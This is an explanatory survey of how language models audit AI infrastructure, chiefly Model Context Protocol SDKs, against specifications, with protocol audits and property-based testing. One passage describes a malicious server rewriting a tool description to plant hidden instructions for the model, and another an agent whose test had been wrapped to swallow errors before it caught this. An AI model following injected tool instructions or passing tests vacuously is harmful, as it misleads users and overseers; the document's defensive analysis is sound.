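# Using language models to audit AI infrastructure against its own specifications

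## What does AI infrastructure promise, and where are the promises written?

AI infrastructure is the shared software that AI models and agents run on. An agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as searching a database or sending a message, and feeds the results back to the model. Most developers build agents at least partly from protocols, libraries and engines that other people maintain, and they rely on the maintainers' descriptions of how that software behaves. Any such description counts here as a specification, whether it is a formal protocol standard or two lines of text inside a function. The software does not always match its specification, and researchers now use language models to look for mismatches.

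### The layers, and one request that crosses them

At the bottom are deep learning libraries such as PyTorch, which supply the numerical operations that make up a neural network. An inference engine runs a trained model and serves its answers; vLLM and Llama.cpp are well-known ones. Above the engine comes the agent framework, such as LangChain or CrewAI. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, define it as reusable infrastructure for building and running agents, with ready-made parts for ordering the steps of a task, keeping track of state, connecting tools and controlling execution. Protocols fix the form and order of the messages that connect an agent to outside tools and data. A software development kit (SDK) implements a protocol in one programming language, so that developers need not write it themselves. (The layering is looser in practice than this makes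 it sound. Llama.cpp, for one, brings its own numerical code and does without PyTorch.)

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether San Francisco is warm enough to go out without a jacket. The assistant can use a weather tool, such as the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*. The application has already fetched the tool's description, which gives its name, `weather_current`, and its two inputs. The caller must supply a location and can choose metric, imperial or kelvin units, with metric as the default.

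The agent framework puts the question and the tool's description into a prompt and sends it to the inference engine. According to *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the engine parses the request, creates a job, splits the prompt into tokens (the word fragments that a model works on), generates new tokens one at a time, and turns them back into text in the format the caller wanted. Generating each token takes a long series of numerical operations, which come from the deep learning library or the engine's own code.

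The engine first returns a request to call `weather_current` for San Francisco in imperial units, which the framework has to recognise as a request rather than an answer. An SDK then wraps the request in a protocol message, and an SDK on the weather server unwraps the message, checks it and passes the arguments to the function that looks up the weather. The reply, 68°F and partly cloudy, travels back the same way, and the framework calls the engine again so that the model can write the user's answer.

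A fault in one layer reaches the next as ordinary data. If the framework loses the units while parsing the model's output, for example, the request still goes through. The server defaults to metric, as the tool's description allows, and the user gets a temperature in Celsius.

### The Model Context Protocol

The protocol in this example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 and that has spread very fast since. It has three roles. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The host creates one client for each server it connects to, and that client handles traffic only with that server. The server provides tools that the model can call, data that it can read, or reusable prompt templates. All three exchange messages in JSON-RPC, an older convention for writing requests and replies as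 structured text.

Clients and servers differ in the features they support, so each needs information about what the other can do. In the revisions up to November 2025, they exchanged this information at the start. The client sent an `initialize` request with its protocol version, its identity and a list of its capabilities. The server replied with the same information about itself, and the client confirmed before ordinary work began. One capability a client can list is elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for something in the middle of a task, such as a missing detail or a confirmation. A server should never send such a request to a client that has not listed elicitation.

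The Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed this opening exchange in its revision of 28 July 2026. Every request now carries the client's version and capabilities, and a client can request the server's list in advance with a separate call, `server/discover`. Any copy of a server can now answer any request without a record of earlier ones. The revision also removed some of the rules that researchers had used to audit older libraries, such as the rule that initialization MUST come first.

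The Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* page lists official SDKs in ten languages and sorts them into three tiers. The TypeScript, Python, C#, Go and Rust SDKs are in the top tier. Under *SDK Tiers*, a top-tier SDK must pass every applicable required test in the project's conformance suite, a fixed set of tests that checks a running implementation against the specification. The second tier requires 80%, and the third has no minimum.

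Many servers use an official SDK instead of implementing the protocol from scratch. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which audits the Python and TypeScript SDKs with the help of a language model, points out that if an SDK omits a check, every client and server built on it lacks that check too, unless its developers add their own.

### Prose, schema and documentation

MCP's maintainers state its requirements in two forms, prose and a schema. The prose is divided into clauses with one requirement each, for example that notifications (messages that expect no reply) MUST NOT include an ID. The schema is a machine-readable file that lists each message type's fields, which of them are compulsory and what values they can take. A tool call, for example, must include the tool's name as text and may include arguments. The maintainers treat the schema, a TypeScript file, as the source of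 truth for all messages, and generate a version from it in the more widely used JSON Schema notation (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The prose covers who may send which message and in what order, which a list of fields cannot easily express.

Frameworks, engines and deep learning libraries seldom have a standard of this kind. The nearest thing is their documentation, which includes user guides, reference pages and docstrings (short descriptions that programmers write in the code at the start of a function). Some of it is as exact as any protocol clause. For example, PyTorch's documentation for softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into something like probabilities, specifies that the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, which anyone can test. Much of the documentation is vaguer and mixes statements about behaviour with advice and examples, so an auditor has to decide which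 sentences are requirements.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Protocol writers mark the strength of a requirement with capitalised keywords, which Bradner's *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (1997) defined. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer can ignore for valid reasons in particular circumstances, but only after understanding and weighing the consequences. For example, an MCP server SHOULD notify clients when its list of tools changes, if it has declared that capability. MAY marks a true option, but an implementation that leaves the option out MUST still work with one that includes it.

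Twenty years later, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) clarified that the keywords have their special meaning only in capitals, and that a text can impose a requirement without using any of them. The front page of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) adopts the capitals rule, but its security principles say in lower case that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. Under the rule, this "must" is ordinary English, yet hardly anyone would read it as optional. The only capitalised instruction about consent on that page is a SHOULD. A tool that collects clauses by searching for capitals, as Sun and colleagues do, would therefore miss the stronger requirement.

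For the June 2025 revision of MCP, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, counted 275 clauses and sorted them by strength:

| Kind of clause | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional MUST | 59 | 21.5% |
| Conditional MUST | 78 | 28.4% |
| Weaker than MUST (SHOULD, MAY and the like) | 138 | 50.2% |

A conditional MUST applies only to software that uses a certain feature or runs in a certain situation. Yang and colleagues group these clauses with the weaker ones and conclude that 78.5% of the specification is not mandatory. That figure fairly describes how much an implementer can avoid by leaving features out. It doesn't show that most departures from the specification are permissible, because a conditional MUST binds any software within its scope as firmly as an unconditional one, and the two kinds together make up half of the clauses. Sorting the clauses also takes judgement,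 so the figures are best taken as approximate. For example, Yang and colleagues cite as a conditional MUST the rule that servers using HTTP must implement OAuth, a standard for authorising access, but in the November 2025 text of the Model Context Protocol, implementations that use HTTP SHOULD, rather than MUST, follow the authorization rules.

### Conformance gaps

Sun and colleagues give the mismatch between specification and software an exact definition. Let $C_s$ be the constraints that the schema states, $C_b$ the behavioural constraints that the prose states, and $V_I$ the set of constraints that an implementation $I$ enforces. The conformance gap is what remains of the stated constraints after taking away the enforced ones:

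$$\mathrm{Gap}(I) = (C_s \setminus V_I) \cup (C_b \setminus V_I)$$

One gap on the schema side involves `costPriority`, a field that an MCP server can include when it asks the host's model to generate text. Its value is a number from 0 to 1 for how much weight to put on keeping the cost down. An SDK that checks that the value is a number, but not that it is in range, accepts 1001.0, as the official Python SDK did when Sun and colleagues tested it.

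Behavioural gaps are harder to demonstrate. Elicitation, for example, has one mode that shows the user a form and another that sends the user to a web address. If a client has listed only the form mode, the server must not send a request in the other mode. But every field in that forbidden request can be present and valid. The fault is in the sequence of messages, so to demonstrate it, a tester has to set up both parties, let them exchange the right capabilities, send the request and observe what the software does with it.

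The definition counts only stated rules that the software fails to enforce, so enforcing an unwritten rule does not create a gap. The result also depends on which rules are included in the stated set. On the behavioural side, Sun and colleagues include only mandatory rules, whereas Yang and colleagues also count recommendations and options that an SDK leaves out, so the totals from the two audits are not directly comparable. The definition also applies to a function with a docstring if "enforce" is changed to "fulfil", because the function has to do what its docstring describes, whereas a protocol library has to enforce a rule on other people's messages.

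### Why gaps stay hidden, and the oracle problem

A missing check makes software more permissive. The value 1001.0 raises no error because the code that would have raised it does not exist, and the program goes on to use the value. Developers' own tests tend to miss this kind of gap because they mostly confirm that valid input gives the right result, and a library handles valid input the same way with or without the check. Conformance suites can miss such gaps too. Both of the SDKs in which Sun and colleagues found them had passed all 42 applicable checks in the official suite.

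Bug reports show that silent faults are also common in neighbouring layers, although the reports cover all kinds of faults, not just departures from a specification. Liu and colleagues classified 929 bugs from five inference engines and found that over 35% appeared as something other than a crash, such as a wrong output, a hang, or a feature that failed while the engine kept running. Zhu and colleagues studied 5,669 bug reports from five agent frameworks and found that incorrect functionality was the main symptom in 76% of them. Both collections contain only bugs that somebody noticed and reported, so the true share of silent faults is probably higher.

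To catch a fault that does not cause a crash, a tester needs an oracle, the technical term for whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is correct. A crash can serve as an oracle without any knowledge of what the software is for. For other faults somebody has to know the right answer, and for much of AI infrastructure nobody does, which is known as the oracle problem. No one can write down in advance, token by token, how a model ought to reply to a given prompt. Liu and colleagues can offer only a list of warning signs for that case (garbled characters, incoherent text, inconsistent outputs, abnormal length and repeated passages), and a bug that made every answer slightly worse could produce none of them.

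A specification can serve as the missing oracle. The value 1001.0 falls outside the specified range of 0 to 1, and a few lines of ordinary code can check that. The rule about elicitation settles its case too, but applying it requires understanding an English sentence and finding the relevant parts of the program. That work used to need a person. A language model can do it for hundreds of clauses, but it can misread the sentence or the code, so an audit's results mean little without its error rates.

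### Three measures of error

A hypothetical library has 100 clauses in its specification and enforces all but 20 of them. An auditor reports 25 gaps, of which 15 are real and 10 concern clauses that the library does enforce.

Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of real faults that the auditor reported, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of correct behaviours that the auditor wrongly reported as faults, here 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. People often confuse this rate with one minus precision, which is the chance that a given report is wrong. That chance is 40% here, and it is the figure that matters to whoever reads the reports.

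Precision can fall even when the auditor stays the same. Suppose the maintainers fix most of the gaps, leaving only 4, and the auditor runs again with the same recall and false positive rate. It finds 3 of the 4 gaps and wrongly reports 12 of the 96 enforced clauses. Precision drops from 60% to 20% because the library has fewer gaps to find.

Researchers can measure precision by checking the reports one at a time. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on the total number of real gaps. The invented library had 20 by assumption, but nobody knows the total for a real library, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance by inspecting a sample of the clauses in which the auditor found nothing wrong.

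## How does a language model compare a protocol library with its written specification?

Researchers developed the basic method on internet protocols, whose specifications are long public documents known as RFCs. Models reason less reliably over long inputs, so an audit has to take one requirement or section at a time and find the code that bears on it. In *An LLM Agent for Functional Bug Detection in Network Protocols* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model first summarises every function in the program, then every file and directory. For each section of the RFC, the model works down through the summaries to the functions that look relevant, reads them, and judges whether they do what the section requires. If it can't tell, it fetches the functions that call this code, or that this code calls, and tries again. It reviews its own reasoning before reporting a bug. The audit found 47 bugs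 in implementations of six protocols. One was in an implementation of Babel, which routers use to share routes. A router that has lost all its usable routes to a destination must send its neighbours a request about any unusable route it still stores, since that route may have recovered. The code looked only for usable routes and never sent the request.

*ProtocolGuard* (Song, Pei and colleagues, 2026) selects the code differently, starting from the message field that a rule mentions and tracing everything in the program that depends on it. It gives the model each rule and its code three times, then tries to confirm the suspected violations by running the program. Many of these faults cause no visible error, so a model inserts an assertion, a line that halts the program when a given condition is false, and the program is sent many messages until one triggers it. For example, Sol, a small server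 for the messaging protocol MQTT, cut overlong client names to fit the available space without warning, so two clients could end up with the same name. The inserted assertion checks the length first, so an overlong name crashes the program. The audit found 158 bugs in 11 programs.

Much of the success comes from finding the right code. When Zheng and colleagues removed the summaries, the number of bugs found fell from 47 to 26. When they instead removed the ability to fetch more functions, it fell to 35. Breaking up the specification also helps. *CornerCase* (2026) uses a model to write tests at the limits of what a protocol allows. The model first lists the constraints in each section, then writes the tests. This two-step process produced up to 22 times as many anomalies as a single request.

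### Looking for the action that a clause requires

Song and colleagues' tracing works only on C programs, but MCP has official SDKs in ten languages, so Yang and colleagues needed a description of code that doesn't depend on the language. They noticed that a typical MCP clause requires an action under some condition, such as sending a certain message when a certain event occurs. In a program, the action is usually a function call, and the condition is an `if` or something similar around it. Their tool therefore reduces each SDK to a list of the functions the code defines and a list of the calls it makes, each with its surrounding condition and its file. The lists have the same format for every language, so the rest of the audit is the same too.

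For each of the 275 clauses in the June 2025 revision, the audit then runs a loop:

1. The model turns the clause into search keywords.
2. The tool looks these up in the two lists and opens the source code at the matches.
3. The model reads that code and gives a verdict on whether the SDK implements the clause, with a score for its confidence.
4. If the score is below a set threshold, the model writes new keywords, based on what it has read so far, and the search starts again.
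5. If the score is still too low after a fixed number of rounds, the model falls back on the whole codebase.

The score is the model's own estimate, and it determines how long the search continues. A model that is confidently wrong in the first round therefore stops searching after that round.

One clause says that servers should notify clients when their list of tools changes. In the TypeScript SDK, the keywords lead to the function `sendToolListChanged`, and the list of calls shows that the code for updating a tool calls it. The model therefore marks the clause as implemented. The Python SDK has an equivalent function, `send_tool_list_changed`, but the list shows no calls to it. When a server adds a tool with `add_tool`, the SDK only stores the tool in memory, so the model marks the clause as missing. A plain text search for the function's name would have found it in both SDKs.

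It's less clear that the Python SDK is at fault. The clause is a SHOULD that applies to servers, and the developer of a Python server can follow it by calling the function after adding a tool. The audit established that the TypeScript SDK sends the notification automatically and the Python SDK doesn't, which is useful to know but less serious than a broken rule. The same doubt applies to another omission, the recommendation that the frequency of pings (short messages that test a connection) be configurable. The Python SDK has no setting for this, but an application can choose its own frequency by calling `send_ping`, which sends one ping per call.

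Across the ten SDKs, the audit flagged 1,270 omissions:

| SDK | Flagged clauses (of 275) | Unconditional MUSTs among them (of 59) |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 80 | 18 |
| TypeScript | 82 | 20 |
| Python | 93 | 17 |
| C# | 98 | 22 |
| Java | 106 | 24 |
| Rust | 116 | 26 |
| Kotlin | 147 | 36 |
| Ruby | 167 | 35 |
| Swift | 170 | 35 |
| PHP | 211 | 42 |
| Total | 1,270 | 275 |

(These totals come from adding up the rows, because some of the totals that Yang and colleagues print don't match theirs. The PHP figure is also doubtful. Their row for PHP accounts for 284 clauses when there are only 275, and their text gives 202 omissions, which would bring the total down to 1,261. That the last column adds up to 275, the number of clauses, is a coincidence.)

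The SDKs were about as likely to lack an absolute requirement as a clause that Yang and colleagues class as optional, a group that includes the conditional MUSTs. Across ten SDKs, the tool flagged 275 of 590 checks on the 59 unconditional clauses, or 47%, and 995 of 2,160 checks on the other 216 clauses, or 46%. These figures don't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that developers mostly comply with the mandatory core and skip what the specification lets them skip. Optional clauses account for 78% of the 1,270 omissions because they make up most of the specification. One possible explanation for the similar rates is that many clauses, strong and weak alike, describe work that SDKs leave to the application, as with the notification and the pings.

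### Would an attacker gain anything?

Yang and colleagues are mainly interested in security, so they added a filter to separate dangerous omissions from ordinary bugs. For each missing clause, a model identifies the message's sender, content and timing. If the omission would let an attacker control the content or timing, the filter marks it as exploitable.

In one case, the attacker gains control over content through access tokens, the credentials that a client presents to a server. The specification forbids a client from sending a server any token that wasn't issued by that server's own authorization server. The Python SDK checks that the client has a token and that it hasn't expired, but not where it came from, so a token for one server can end up at another. With the pings, the attacker controls only timing, and could send them fast enough to exhaust the other side. Yang and colleagues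 classify the missing tool notification as giving control over both content and timing.

The filter marked 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable, so it barely narrowed the list, probably because of how it defines "exploitable". Almost every clause in a protocol governs what somebody sends or when they send it, so removing almost any clause leaves the content or the timing less restricted. The filter also passed omissions that don't exist. Human reviewers rejected about one in seven of the omissions they sampled, which implies well over a hundred false ones in the full list, and the filter could have removed at most five of those. Yang and colleagues report no similar check of the filter's classifications.

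Their leading example, the tool notification, is weak as an attack. In their scenario, a malicious server rewrites the description of one of its tools to include hidden instructions for the model. Because the Python SDK sends no notification, the client has no sign that anything has changed. But the attacker runs the server and could also suppress the notification in the TypeScript SDK by editing the server's copy of the library, so a client can't rely on the notification to detect an attack by a malicious server.

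Clients don't always act on the notification either. In the forum post *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user of the code editor Cursor described a test in which a server added a second tool mid-session and sent the notification, but the tool stayed unavailable until the session restarted. The user reported the same behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Code. The omission probably hurts users of honest servers most, because their clients keep using an outdated list of tools.

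The token case is much stronger. The clause is a MUST NOT, the missing check belongs in the client library, and its absence leads directly to a credential reaching the wrong party. The filter gave the token case the same label as the pings, so anyone looking for the serious omissions still has to go through the list by hand.

### Keeping the model away from the schema

Sun and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using the language model less. An SDK's message definitions are machine-readable, like MCP's schema, so ordinary code can compare the two exactly, and they use the model only for the prose. They used their tool, MCPGuard, to audit version 1.26.0 of the Python SDK and version 1.29.0 of the TypeScript SDK against the November 2025 revision.

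On the schema side, MCPGuard turns each constraint into a record with four parts: the message type, the field, the kind of constraint and the expected value. The limit on `costPriority`, the weight that a server puts on keeping costs down, becomes

$$(\text{ModelPreferences},\ \text{costPriority},\ \text{range},\ [0,1])$$

An adapter for each language then extracts the matching information from the SDK. Both SDKs define their messages with a validation library, Pydantic in Python and Zod in TypeScript, and these definitions contain the checks that run when a message arrives. The Python SDK defines `costPriority` as `float | None`, meaning a decimal number or nothing, with no lower or upper bound. The schema does set a range, so the field becomes a candidate, a suspected fault that still needs checking. A few fixed rules suppress differences that don't matter, such as when the SDK checks a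 message's ID in an outer wrapper instead of in the message itself.

To check the candidate, MCPGuard builds a message with simple values in the compulsory fields, sets `costPriority` to 1001.0, and passes it to the SDK's real validation code, which accepts it. No model had to judge anything along the way. MCPGuard also saves a small test with another value out of range, 999.0, which the maintainers can run after a fix. (This particular field may not be around for long. The Model Context Protocol project deprecated sampling, the feature it belongs to, in July 2026. Deprecated features still work, however, and the Agentic AI Foundation, to which Anthropic donated the protocol, gives a minimum of 12 months before any removal.)

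For the prose, MCPGuard collects every sentence with a capitalised keyword, 485 in all. It takes search words from each sentence, such as message names and code identifiers, and gathers the complete functions that contain any of them, up to a limit of 4,000 characters, or roughly 100 lines. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 receives the rule and this slice of code, and decides whether the code seems to omit the required check. It does so three times, and the rule becomes a candidate if a majority of the votes report a violation. (Sun and colleagues also require an agreement of at least 0.6, but two votes out of three already make 0.67.)

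This method handles the rule about elicitation modes well. The search finds a function, `assertCapabilityForMethod`, that checks whether the client supports elicitation at all but doesn't compare the requested mode with the modes the client has listed. The whole mistake is visible in that one function, so a short slice is enough to show it.

Voting helps when the model gives different answers across runs, but not when the slice lacks the decisive lines, because all three votes are based on the same incomplete code. This happened with the rule that a client and server must complete initialization before they do anything else. The slice contained no check for it, and the model reported a violation. MCPGuard then set up a real session between a client and a server and sent a request before initialization was complete. A layer of the SDK outside the slice refused the request with an error, so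 MCPGuard rejected the candidate violation.

That last step, adjudication, applies to every candidate from the prose. MCPGuard examines the complete function, its callers and the functions it calls to establish which party the rule binds and whether the SDK is responsible for enforcing it. Where possible, it has a model write a short program that commits the violation, then runs the program in isolation. Some of these programs contact the server without an SDK, because an SDK on the sending side might block the bad message. A candidate counts as a finding only if the evidence confirms it, and most candidates from the prose are not confirmed.

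### Which gaps survived

MCPGuard confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK. Seven appear in both, so 25 are distinct. Of these, 22 came from the exact comparison with the schema and only three from the model's reading of the prose. MCPGuard reproduced every schema gap by running the SDK, while the evidence for the prose gaps is a review of the full source code, plus a running test where one was available. The SDK developers reproduced and confirmed the reported findings.

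| Kind of gap | Python | TypeScript | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory field not enforced | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Numeric range not enforced | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Web address or other URI not checked | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| URI template not checked | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Byte encoding not checked | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule from the prose | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 19 | 7 |

The TypeScript SDK enforces numeric ranges and byte encodings that the Python SDK doesn't, but it accepts any text in 12 fields that should hold a URI, most of which the Python SDK checks. Both teams had the same schema, so the gaps probably come largely from what each validation library makes easy. Convenience features can also create gaps. In one case, the schema requires a field, but the SDK fills in a default value when it's missing, so the application receives a complete message with no sign that the sender broke the rule.

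How serious the schema gaps are is debatable. There are 27 if gaps found in both SDKs are counted twice, and 21 of those concern the format of a text field. By default, JSON Schema treats a format as a note that validators don't have to enforce. On a lenient reading, then, an SDK that accepts a malformed web address is careless but doesn't violate the schema, whereas one that ignores a range or a required field violates it on any reading.

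The small number of gaps from the prose is also hard to reconcile with the earlier audit. Yang and colleagues flagged 93 clauses in the Python SDK and 82 in the TypeScript SDK, while Sun and colleagues confirmed two in Python and three in TypeScript. Some of the difference arises because Sun and colleagues examined a later revision, counted only mandatory rules and discarded whatever they couldn't confirm. But even counting only unconditional MUSTs, Yang and colleagues flagged 17 clauses in Python and 20 in TypeScript.

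Another likely reason is that the two tools treat missing code differently. If Yang and colleagues' tool finds no code in an SDK that carries out a clause, it counts that as evidence of an omission. If MCPGuard finds no relevant function, it skips the rule, as it did for 136 of the 485 rules in Python and 146 in TypeScript. An SDK that lacks a feature entirely would therefore appear many times in Yang and colleagues' list but might never appear in MCPGuard's. Skipping is appropriate for some of those rules, because they bind the application or the user and have no place in an SDK. But the 25 gaps are a minimum, and nobody has established how many more the skipped rules contain.

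### The official suite and 32 public servers

Sun and colleagues ran MCP's official conformance suite on the same versions of both SDKs that MCPGuard audited, and both passed 42 checks covering 30 scenarios. The SDKs scored 96 and 94 on a separate suite from the company Yaw Labs and passed all of its required checks. Neither suite revealed any of the gaps that MCPGuard confirmed.

Each suite connects to an example server built with the SDK and observes its behaviour from outside, mostly while sending it valid messages. To find the `costPriority` gap, a suite would have to send an illegal value, and if its client used the same SDK, the client might block it. The suites do cover how connections open, which status codes come back and which features respond, and MCPGuard checks little of that. The official suite is also new. Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/conformance*, a package page for an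 earlier version, carries the project's warning that the suite is unstable and still in progress. An SDK that passes it probably handles normal traffic correctly but may still mishandle bad input.

The suite has since become more demanding. The Model Context Protocol project now requires a test scenario for any change to the protocol's observable behaviour before the change becomes final. A file must link every MUST and SHOULD in the change to a check, or give a documented reason for leaving it out. According to Carleton (2026), one of the protocol's core maintainers, the July 2026 revision was the first under this rule. A top-tier SDK can also lose its place if its latest release fails any existing test for four weeks in a row, according to the project's page on tiers. A new rule like the one on elicitation modes would now get a check. A limit like the one on `costPriority` might still go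 unchecked, because it appears in the schema as a pair of numbers, with no MUST to link to a check.

A gap in an SDK matters less if the developers who use it add their own checks. To find out whether they do, Sun and colleagues tried three malformed values on 32 public servers built in TypeScript, from companies including Adobe, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft. They sent each server one harmless request per value. Two of the values were web addresses in the client's description of itself, which it sends when it connects: `websiteUrl`, the address of its website, and `icon.src`, the address of its icon. All 32 servers accepted both. The third was the identifier in a request to read a resource, meaning a piece of data that the server offers:

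| Response to the malformed resource identifier | Servers |
|---|---|
| Rejected it | 15 |
| Looked for the resource and reported that it wasn't there | 5 |
| Accepted it | 1 |
| Did not offer resources or the method | 11 |

The result for the two addresses shows that real servers have the same gap, as one would expect if they all rely on the same library. It doesn't show that anyone is at risk, because a bad web address from the client would be dangerous only if a server displayed or opened it. Most servers were stricter when they had to use the value. Of the 21 that could answer, 15 rejected the identifier outright, and five more searched for a resource that didn't exist and reported that, which is not ideal but harmless in itself. Developers seem to add their own checks where a bad value would cause them problems, and leave the rest to the SDK.

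### Searching a formal model for violations

Both audits start from a clause and look for the corresponding code. But some faults appear only after a particular series of steps, which nobody may think to check. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) use a method that was common in protocol research long before language models. They build a small mathematical model of the protocol, have a program search it for sequences that break a rule, and then try those sequences on the real software. They apply this method to MCP and four other agent protocols, including A2A, which lets agents delegate tasks to one another.

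They first extract the clauses and record, for each one, who acts, what triggers the action, what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. This step depends on people interpreting the documents, and they name no language model for any part of the process. They extracted 37 clauses for MCP, while the other two teams collected 275 and 485 from later revisions. They also label each action as part of the protocol, a chance event such as an expiring credential, or the work of an attacker. The labels show whether a violation needs an attacker or can happen in ordinary use.

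The second step turns these records into a model in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and the permitted steps between them. The property that the system should keep is an invariant, a statement that has to be true in every state the system can reach. For example, one of Zheng and Zhang's invariants says that once a session $s$ has closed, its credentials must no longer work:

$$\text{session\_state}[s] = \text{CLOSED} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{credentials}[s] = \text{REVOKED}$$

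A program called a model checker then works through every reachable state, looking for one where this property is false. If the protocol doesn't require anyone to revoke credentials, it soon finds one by opening a session, obtaining a credential and closing the session. The model checker outputs these steps, and Zheng and Zhang's tool translates them into real calls to an SDK. The tool makes the calls in order and checks whether the same property fails in the running software.

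This search is exhaustive, which reading code can never be, but only for a very small system. The models contain two or three agents and two capabilities, so the search would miss a fault that needs more. The result also depends on whether the model is faithful to the text. Zheng and Zhang allow for this by giving one label to violations caused by a mistake in their own model and another to those caused by an ambiguous specification.

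A violation in the model may not be a conformance gap, because the invariants express 11 security principles that Zheng and Zhang chose, and the protocols don't mandate all of them. Zheng and Zhang sort each property by whether the specification requires it, recommends it or doesn't mention it. For instance, A2A's specification doesn't include the rule that an agent can't delegate more authority than it has. An SDK that permits such delegation still conforms to the specification, and the violation is a reason to improve the specification. For MCP, the invariant about credentials is based only on a recommendation that servers enforce expiry and rotation.

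Zheng and Zhang checked models of five protocols against 11 principles and found 33 violations, and they found more when they modelled protocols working together. They then ran 42 tests on SDKs and official example servers, and it is unclear what these tests confirmed. They say in their introduction that the tests confirmed violations in real implementations, but in their discussion they describe the testing as ongoing. They give no count of confirmed faults and are withholding the details until the maintainers have had time to respond.

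The one clear case Zheng and Zhang name is MCP's requirement that servers MUST sanitize tool outputs, which means removing dangerous content from a tool's results before they reach the model. According to Zheng and Zhang, the reference SDK does no sanitizing. But the rule applies to servers, and a general library can't easily identify which parts of a weather report or a legal document are dangerous, so it's debatable whether the SDK or the server's developer should do the work. Finding this gap also didn't require a model checker, because Zheng and Zhang's tests include a search of the source code for missing sanitization, which would have found it directly. They have not yet published an SDK fault that only the model checker's search through sequences could have found.

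## How does a language model turn documentation into tests?

Outside the protocol layer, auditors rarely have a list of clauses to work through, but many sentences in the documentation apply to every valid input. One example is PyTorch's statement that the outputs of softmax sum to 1. An auditor can check this by running softmax on many inputs and adding up the outputs each time. Programmers have had tools for this kind of testing since 2000, but many found it hard to think of good statements to test, which language models can now supply.

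### Property, generator and oracle

An ordinary test checks an example. A developer writes, for instance, that sorting [1, 3, 2] must give [1, 2, 3]. A property-based test checks a general statement on many generated inputs, and it has three parts. The property is the statement, the generator produces the inputs, and the oracle checks each output against the property. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the full claim as

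$$\forall x \in X:\ \mathrm{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the program, $X$ the set of possible inputs, $\mathrm{pre}(x)$ the condition that makes an input valid, and $P$ the property. $X$ is usually too large to try in full, so the test draws a sample. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for such tests, draws 100 inputs by default. When one fails, Hypothesis looks for a smaller input that also fails, so the developer has less to read.

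Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, give the example of a faulty sorting function. It takes the first number in a list, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, and sorts each group in the same way. Numbers equal to the first one belong to neither group, so the function loses them. A test like this one catches the fault:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))        # generator
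def test_sort(xs):
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert in_order(ys)                # oracle, first check
    assert same_elements(xs, ys)       # oracle, second check
```

Given the list [0, 0], the function returns [0]. This output is in order, so the first check passes, and only the second detects the missing number. If the generator never produced lists with repeated numbers, neither check would detect the fault.

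In an audit, the language model finds a property in the documentation, works out which inputs are valid, and writes the generator and the oracle as code. The test can then run thousands of times without the model, and any failure comes with an input that somebody else can try. If the model misreads the documentation, however, the test will contain the same mistake and may fail on correct software or pass on faulty software.

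The generator can take more thought to write than the property. The JAX function `jax.lax.pmean` averages an array over groups of devices, and its documentation requires the groups to cover every device exactly once, which random groups rarely do. Naziri and colleagues describe a test in which the model's generator gives each device a group label and then groups the devices by label, so every generated input is valid. The oracle computes the same averages with the numerical library NumPy and compares the results.

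### An agent that runs its own tests

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) introduced Agentic-PBT, the tool that wrote the `pmean` test, in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*. An earlier tool, Proptest-AI, prompted a model to write tests from one function's documentation but never ran them itself. At best, 42% of those tests ran without error and passed. Agentic-PBT is a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can read files and run commands, so it can run its tests and correct them.

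The agent receives the name of a module, file or function. It reads the source code, the documentation and the code that calls the target, then proposes properties to test. The prompt suggests common patterns, such as checking that decoding an encoded value returns the original. It also sets a limit: "Only test properties that the code is explicitly claiming to have." The claim can be in a docstring, a comment or the way other code uses the function. The prompt also tells the agent to write an input generator that leaves out some valid inputs rather than include invalid ones.

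When a test fails, the agent checks whether the failure happens every time, whether a real caller could supply the input, and whether the code is documented as having the property being tested. If the failure looks like a false alarm, the agent revises the test and runs it again. If it looks like a bug, the agent writes a report with the test, the failing input, a short script that reproduces the fault and, where possible, a patch.

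The agent also checks that passing tests are meaningful. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a run in which a test passed at first, but the agent noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in code that caught every error. Without the wrapper, the test failed because of a real bug.

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. In a reviewed sample, a little over half of the reports were valid. One report concerned `slice_dictionary`, a function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud that splits a dictionary into chunks. The agent tested the property that merging the chunks gives back the original dictionary. With two entries and a chunk size of one, the function returned the first entry twice and never the second, because it went back to the start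 of the dictionary for every chunk.

The agent sometimes tested properties that weren't stated in the code. NumPy's `wald` function draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The agent took this fact from general mathematics, tested for it, and got negative numbers when the mean was 100 million. The docstring arguably implies the property by naming the distribution, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

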